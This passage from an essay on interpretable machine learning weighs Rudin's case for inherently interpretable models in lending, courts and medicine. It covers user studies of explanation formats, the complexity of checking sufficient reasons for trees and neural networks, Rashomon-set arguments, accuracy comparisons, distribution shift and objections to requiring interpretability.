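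Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from an equation that multiplies powers of an applicant's features and simplified it into an if-then rule, a scorecard and a tally of warning signs. In a survey of 36 people, respondents correctly identified how a given feature affected the prediction in 92 to 100 per cent of answers, whichever format they saw. They rated all three simplified formats as easier to understand than the equation. Respondents from finance and risk management mostly preferred the if-then rule, while AI researchers mostly preferred the scorecard or the tally.

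Respondents didn't know how well each format predicted. On one set of loans, the equation scored 0.89 on a standard measure of how well a model picks out defaults, while the scorecard made from it scored 0.33. Random guessing would score 0.10. Lumadjeng and colleagues used fixed cut-off points and didn't try to train the best possible scorecard, so the loss is not typical of scorecards in general. But it does show that people can find a format easy to read even when it has lost most of the original model's usefulness.

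Ease of reading may also have little effect on people's decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with the help of a conversational AI system that explained its advice in different formats. Decision trees required the least mental effort and flowcharts the most, although the two look much alike. The clinicians trusted highlighted text most. The format had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but with so few clinicians the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

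### Complexity class as a predictor

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a query's complexity class predicts how well people can answer it. Slack and colleagues' operation count comes closest, but it measures the work of running a model once rather than how the work of finding an explanation grows with the model's size.

The other experiments don't test the prediction either, because all their tasks take polynomial time. A computer can easily run a tree, a linear model or a network on an input and check the effect of a given change. The search for a change in *Rules or Weights?* was limited to one feature, so a program can try the features of a tree or a linear model one at a time. The differences the experiments found came from things that complexity classes leave out, such as the number of concepts, the amount of arithmetic and what the format leads people to notice.

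Researchers who need to compare many models usually use size as a stand-in for interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets and used measures such as the size of a tree or the number of features in a linear model. They didn't rank types of model by interpretability, because they saw no consistent and objective way to do so.

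An experiment could directly test whether complexity classes predict human difficulty. In theory, finding a shortest sufficient reason is easier for linear models than for trees, while counting the inputs that a model accepts is harder. An experimenter could give people the same function as a tree and as a set of weights, ask both questions, and increase the number of features from four to perhaps ten. If the theory predicts human difficulty, the time people need should grow faster with the tree for the first question and with the weights for the second. A general preference for diagrams or for arithmetic couldn't explain both results. However, the weights would need many digits, because counting is easy for a linear model with small weights, and long numbers would slow people down for reasons unrelated to complexity. Testing only the first question would avoid that problem, but then a general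 dislike of large diagrams could produce the same result.

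## The argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Neither the theorems nor the experiments settle which models a court, a hospital or a lender should use. Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models has four main premises:

1. People who make or face high-stakes decisions need explanations that are faithful to what the model computes.
2. Post-hoc explanations of black boxes are never completely faithful.
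3. An inherently interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful.
4. An interpretable model need not be less accurate, particularly on structured data with meaningful features.

She proposes that regulators consider banning the deployment of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. A weaker version would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

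Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found a list of three rules that does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its rates of false alarms and missed arrests are similar to those of COMPAS.

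The stronger rule is also hard to apply, because finding the best short rule list is computationally hard in the worst case. A company that searches and finds nothing hasn't shown that no accurate list exists. CORELS avoided this problem on the Broward data. In less than a minute, it found a list and proved that no other list struck a better balance between errors and length. Neural networks are usually easier to train than interpretable models, but questions about a network are usually harder to answer.

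### Explanations that are partial but exact

Rudin defends the second premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the black box completely would equal it, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong a tenth of the time, and nobody can tell when.

The dilemma that an explanation must either copy a model or distort it applies to a second model that imitates the first on every input. A sufficient reason is a different kind of explanation, because it can be exactly true of a model without reproducing it. On the scorecard, the statement that income and savings guarantee acceptance is true of the four applicants it covers and doesn't apply to the other twelve. It would be just as true of a neural network that computed the same function, although nobody could rebuild the network from it.

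Rudin herself describes this kind of explanation. A loan model might contain hundreds of combinations of conditions that each lead to a denial. The lender can show a client the one combination that applies, which guarantees a denial whatever else is in the client's file. She presents this as an advantage of interpretable models, but a statement of the same form can be true of any model.

Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending. Most use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule that uses race. Anyone who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores.

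A subset-minimal sufficient reason can't include a feature the model ignores, because the other features would still suffice without it. This guarantee depends on counting every combination of features as possible. Suppose a lender's model ignores car ownership and accepts anyone with an income and savings, and every past applicant with a car had both. If only the combinations seen in past applicants count as possible, owning a car is a minimum sufficient reason for acceptance.

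Even an exact reason describes what a model does, not how it does it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls a second model that reproduces a black box's results a "how-possibly" explanation, because it shows one way the black box might work. A sufficient reason does not describe even a possible mechanism. It is enough for an applicant who wants to know what settled the decision, but an engineer looking for a fault inside the network needs more.

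The second premise still fairly describes the tools in common use. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned explanations back into predictions by adding up the effects given for each feature. They tested four kinds of black box on 13 datasets. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the black boxes' own outputs. For LIME, which fits a linear model around each input, the figure was 54 per cent, or 76 per cent after rescaling. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) mentions, among the critics' evidence, the more troubling finding that some post-hoc methods gave intuitively reassuring explanations of untrained models.

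### Letting an outsider check the reason

Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that its lending model rejects everyone with debts and no income. The applicant's adviser doubts this and has a copy of the model. If the model is a decision tree or a linear model of ordinary size, a program on a laptop can determine for certain, in a moment, whether the statement is true.

If the model is a neural network, the check is coNP-complete. A single accepted applicant with debts and no income would disprove the statement, but the adviser may be unable to find one. If the statement is true, it may have no short proof unless NP equals coNP, so the lender can't always supply one. A solver may complete the check for a particular network, but the adviser can't count on that, especially if the lender built the network to resist inspection.

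The complexity results support Rudin's argument most strongly by showing that a reason for a tree's decision can be checked quickly. The adviser can check whatever reason the lender offers, so nobody has to accept that the shortest reason is the best. Finding a minimum reason is NP-complete for trees, but that work falls on the lender. The adviser only has to confirm that the reason suffices and then, by dropping each feature in turn, that every feature is needed. The adviser doesn't have to trust the lender's software or be good at reading trees. The limit on checking time holds for every tree up to a given size, including one that a dishonest lender designed.

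Some statements about networks are also easy to check. If the lender claims that the applicant would have succeeded with savings, the adviser can run the network on the changed application. It is hard, however, to confirm that no smaller change would have been enough.

Sampling further weakens the case for trees and linear models, because it works for any model that is quick to run, even if the adviser can't see inside it. If a reason failed for 1 per cent of completions, the chance that 1,000 random completions would all pass the test would be about four in 100,000. So the adviser can soon be confident that a reason holds for nearly every combination of the other features. Trees and linear models have an advantage only in ruling out any remaining exceptions.

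Those exceptions can matter a great deal in a dispute. With 30 open features there are about a billion completions, and a real applicant is one of them. A lender that wanted to could treat a small group differently in a share of completions too small for sampling to find. When nobody has a motive to hide anything, a reason that holds 99.9 per cent of the time is probably good enough, and the coNP-completeness of the exact check matters much less.

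A true explanation can also mislead if its reader assumes too much. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who is refused a loan. The bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000, so she saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable and that being two years older won't affect the outcome. With a complicated model, either assumption can be wrong, even though the bank correctly described the smallest change that would have led to approval when she first applied.

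Günther and colleagues propose that the bank add an explanation card with guarantees about how far its advice extends. In their example, which uses a decision tree, a card advises a customer to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. The advice stays valid for any larger amount as long as the customer doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other credits make no difference, but a change of job might. With yes/no features, guaranteeing that an approval will survive any change in certain features means that the remaining features are a sufficient reason for it. Checking the card is therefore easy for a tree and coNP-complete for networks. Cards would make post-hoc explanations less misleading, but a bank with a complicated network may be unable to work out which guarantees it can give.

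### Small models rather than simple classes

A model can belong to a class usually considered simple and still be hard to check. CORELS produces decision lists, and checking a sufficient reason is as hard for decision lists in general as it is for neural networks. The Broward list is easy to check because it has only three short rules. Anyone can go through them and confirm that being over 23 with at most three prior offences guarantees a prediction of no arrest. A decision list with 2,000 long rules would not be as easy to check.

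Combining models that are easy to interpret doesn't always produce another one, as random forests show, and even a single decision tree can be too large to follow in one pass. A regulator relying on the complexity results would therefore have to limit the size of models as well as their type.

Some models that Rudin counts as interpretable also fail this test. For image recognition, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These comparisons are the model's actual computation, so they are faithful in her sense. But a neural network computes each similarity, so guaranteeing that certain pixels are enough to determine the classification poses the same difficulty as with any other network.

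A model's explanations can be easy to check even when its features aren't meaningful. The queries are defined over whatever features the model uses, so a tree might test a score that a neural network computed from the applicant's photograph. The reason "the score is above 0.7" would then be exact and easy to confirm, but almost useless to the applicant.

An interpretable model can still make unjust decisions. A lender that rejected every applicant from one district could explain each rejection with a single feature, and any outsider could verify the explanation. That would help a court stop the practice, but it wouldn't make the practice any fairer. Removing the offending feature may not be enough. A model that ignores race can still treat racial groups differently through age and criminal history, so confirming that it never uses race doesn't show whether the result is acceptable.

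### Why an accurate simple model may exist

The fourth premise, about accuracy, doesn't depend on complexity theory. Rudin supports it partly with an argument about the number of good models. In the 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the error of a model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat f$ be the best model in a class $\mathcal F$. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that comes within $\theta$ of the best:

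$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

Rudin argues that if the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable one.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the argument precise. Suppose a share $r$ of the models in a large class are nearly as good as the best, and the simple models are a random sample of $m$ models from that class. The probability that at least one simple model is good is then about

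$$1-(1-r)^m.$$

If 1 per cent of 100,000 models are good, 526 simple models are enough to make this probability 99.5 per cent.

A lender needs to know only that one good simple model exists. That model will do about as well on a large set of past loans as it does in general, and the simple model that best fits those loans will do at least as well on them. Suppose the good simple model's true error rate is at most two percentage points above that of the best complex model. With 10,000 past loans, the best-fitting simple model's error on those loans will, with 95 per cent confidence, be at most 3.2 points above the complex model's true error rate. If the class of simple models is small, the best-fitting one will also do about as well on new loans as it did on the past ones.

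Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is an artificial assumption, and their measurements show that their argument depends heavily on it. On 38 datasets, they estimated the share of depth-seven decision trees with an error within five percentage points of the best. Even in the datasets where they called this share large, it was about $10^{-39}$ or $10^{-40}$. It is this small largely because most trees have the wrong labels on their leaves. A tree of depth seven can have 128 leaves, and random labels would all be right about once in $3\times10^{38}$ tries. With 20 yes/no features, there are fewer than $10^{12}$ trees of depth three. If these were a random sample of the depth-seven trees, almost certainly none of them would be accurate.

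So if simple models are often accurate, it must be because they are not scattered at random. Another theorem in the paper replaces random sampling with the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If similar models also have similar errors, then a larger Rashomon set contains more of the simple models. But a sceptic about simple models would doubt the first assumption, and Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

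Their experiments provide a more useful rule of thumb. Where the Rashomon set was large, five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, performed within about five percentage points of one another, and all did similarly well on new data. A lender can therefore run several standard methods first. If they all do about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model. This is only a rough guide, because five points is far more than the accuracy differences people usually argue about.

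Noise in the data is one reason to expect such cases. If loan repayment depends largely on events that no application form records, a more complex model has little more to learn from the form. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that practitioners who suspect noise in their data can expect simpler models to do well, even if they don't know how much noise there is. On 19 datasets, it found that the share of good models fell as the trees or linear models became more complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin goes further and states that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated black boxes on most noisy tabular problems. This claim is empirical, so the evidence for it has to come from comparisons of accuracy.

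### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Some of Rudin's examples are close to the lender's problem. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes. An additive model adds up one curve per feature, so income, for example, can count for a lot up to a point and for little beyond it. The model is also easy to check, because a program can find the lowest total an applicant could get by adding up the lowest point on each open feature's curve.

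Selbæk and Hammer found a small but consistent loss. They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. The results are averages over the classification datasets in their study:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
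| Predictions rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictions rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

The black boxes ordered about 17 more pairs per thousand correctly than the additive model did. Selbæk and Hammer take this as evidence against Rudin, although they say it doesn't settle the debate. In their view, combining a black box with a SHAP explanation keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown.

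But their own theory suggests that the explanations in the table leave out the part of the black boxes that makes them more accurate. The black boxes do better because they use interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, while the explanations only add up separate effects. An applicant whose result depends on an interaction would get an explanation that omits the deciding factor.

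The data are also a poor match for high-stakes decisions. Only three of the eight classification datasets concern medical diagnosis, and the others include wine quality, spam and speech sounds. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known credit dataset because most of its features have only two values, which makes different explanation curves impossible to tell apart. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, but it removed the dataset closest to Rudin's concerns.

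Newer interpretable methods come closer to black boxes in accuracy, but they are interpretable in a weaker sense. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) starts from TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, and changes its last step so that users can see how much weight each past case has in a prediction. On 55 datasets, the three interpretable versions had an average accuracy of 82.8 to 82.9 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent for TabICL and 83.3 per cent for an ensemble of TabICL models. But the weights depend on 512 numbers that a neural network computes for each case, so users can see which past cases count but can't easily see why the network treats them as similar.

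*XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched black-box models on some datasets and was slightly worse than the best of them on others. This is good news for people who want interpretable networks, but it also implies that using a standard interpretable model usually meant losing some accuracy. Those standard models are the ones that, according to the theorems, are easy to check.

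Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, on 79 classification datasets. They found no stable ranking of methods, and the properties of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would do best. To follow Rudin's weaker rule, an organisation would therefore have to try several methods before it could report how well interpretable models perform. Methods that search for very sparse models also took much longer to train.

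These comparisons support a moderate version of the fourth premise. On tabular data, using a good interpretable model often lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points, and sometimes not at all. But the stronger version of Rudin's rule applies only when performance is the same, so even a small loss would allow the black box. A regulator would have to decide how large a difference counts.

### When conditions change

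The model that is most accurate on past cases may be less accurate on new ones, because hospitals change their procedures and economies go through booms and recessions.

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a linear model has the advantage. Suppose the outcome is a linear part that stays the same plus a nonlinear pattern that may change. Let the pattern have strength 1 where the model was developed and strength $a$ where people use it. A flexible model that learned the full pattern is off by $1-a$, while a linear model that ignores it is off by $a$. Their extra squared errors are proportional to

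$$(1-a)^2\quad\text{and}\quad a^2,$$

so the linear model predicts better whenever the pattern keeps less than half its strength. If the pattern is stable, the flexible model wins. And if it is the linear part that changes, being linear is no protection.

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, presents evidence that simple models maintain their performance better on later data. On public records of loans from 2011 to 2016, a transformer (a type of neural network) had an AUC of 0.720 on the training period, which fell by 0.039 on later loans. The AUC of boosted trees fell by 0.020, while that of a logistic regression with eight expert-chosen features rose by 0.020.

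These figures measure how much each model's performance changed, not how well it predicted afterwards. In Lukas's second example, which predicts deaths in intensive care from 68,546 hospital stays, a neural network's score fell from 0.954 to 0.760, while a logistic regression's barely changed. But in its worst period the network still scored 0.740, compared with 0.716 for the regression. Part of the network's fall may also be due to overfitting rather than changing conditions, because its score on the training period was so close to perfect.

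Lukas considers the more stable model better in such cases. That makes sense for a hospital that has to know in advance how far to trust its model, but one that mainly wants to identify as many high-risk patients as possible would still choose the network.

### Objections to requiring interpretability

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argued that interpretability is valuable at most as a means to other ends, such as making decisions that are justified and free of discrimination. People can often pursue these ends directly. For example, a regulator can check whether a lender approves fewer women than men by counting approvals, whatever kind of model the lender uses.

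This is right about many goals, and the complexity results don't imply that interpretability is valuable in itself. But a rejected applicant can't learn from group statistics whether the reason in the lender's letter is true. To contest the decision, the applicant needs a statement about it that someone other than the lender can verify. Tractable checking is one way to make that verification practical, and when the stated reason must be exact, there may be no equally reliable substitute.

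A second objection is that accuracy matters more than explanations when lives are at stake. A doctor could point to the intensive-care results and ask why patients should accept less accurate predictions for the sake of a model that is easier to check. Rudin replies that a model's accuracy on a fixed dataset differs from the accuracy of the whole decision. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results led her team to correct errors in the data and false assumptions, which improved predictions more than any choice of algorithm.

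She also argues that people have to combine a model's output with facts it doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. And if each entry on a 130-item form has a 1 per cent chance of containing a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms will have at least one. These are good arguments for publishing models and keeping them short. They don't favour a particular class of model, since typing errors would be just as likely in the data entered for a linear model with 130 features.

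The evidence that people use transparency well is weaker. In the experiments with apartment prices, participants who saw a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its errors. Rudin's reply applies best to analysts who have time to study a model and improve the data. A hospital or court would have to test the model together with the busy doctor or judge who uses it.

The Rashomon argument creates a difficulty. If many models are almost equally accurate, they may reach different decisions about the same applicant, and for different reasons. A lender can choose one model and explain its decision faithfully, but the applicant can fairly ask why the lender should use that model when another that predicts just as well would have approved the loan. Rudin considers the variety an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find most sensible. She also says that the variables in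 a purely predictive model needn't reflect causes. So a faithful explanation shows why the lender's model rejected the applicant, but not that this reason made the applicant a bad risk.

Interpretable models can also be hard to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that matching a black box's accuracy takes considerable expertise in the subject. Rudin agrees that the work is demanding and that many organisations lack trained analysts, but argues that in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time.

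Rudin thinks there is also a commercial obstacle, which only policy can remove. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but hardly for a rule list that fits on a card. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS seems to be a model that would be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that then become public. Without some such arrangement, requiring tractable models would achieve little. If a lender keeps its decision tree secret, an applicant's adviser can at most submit test applications and look at the answers, as with a secret neural network.
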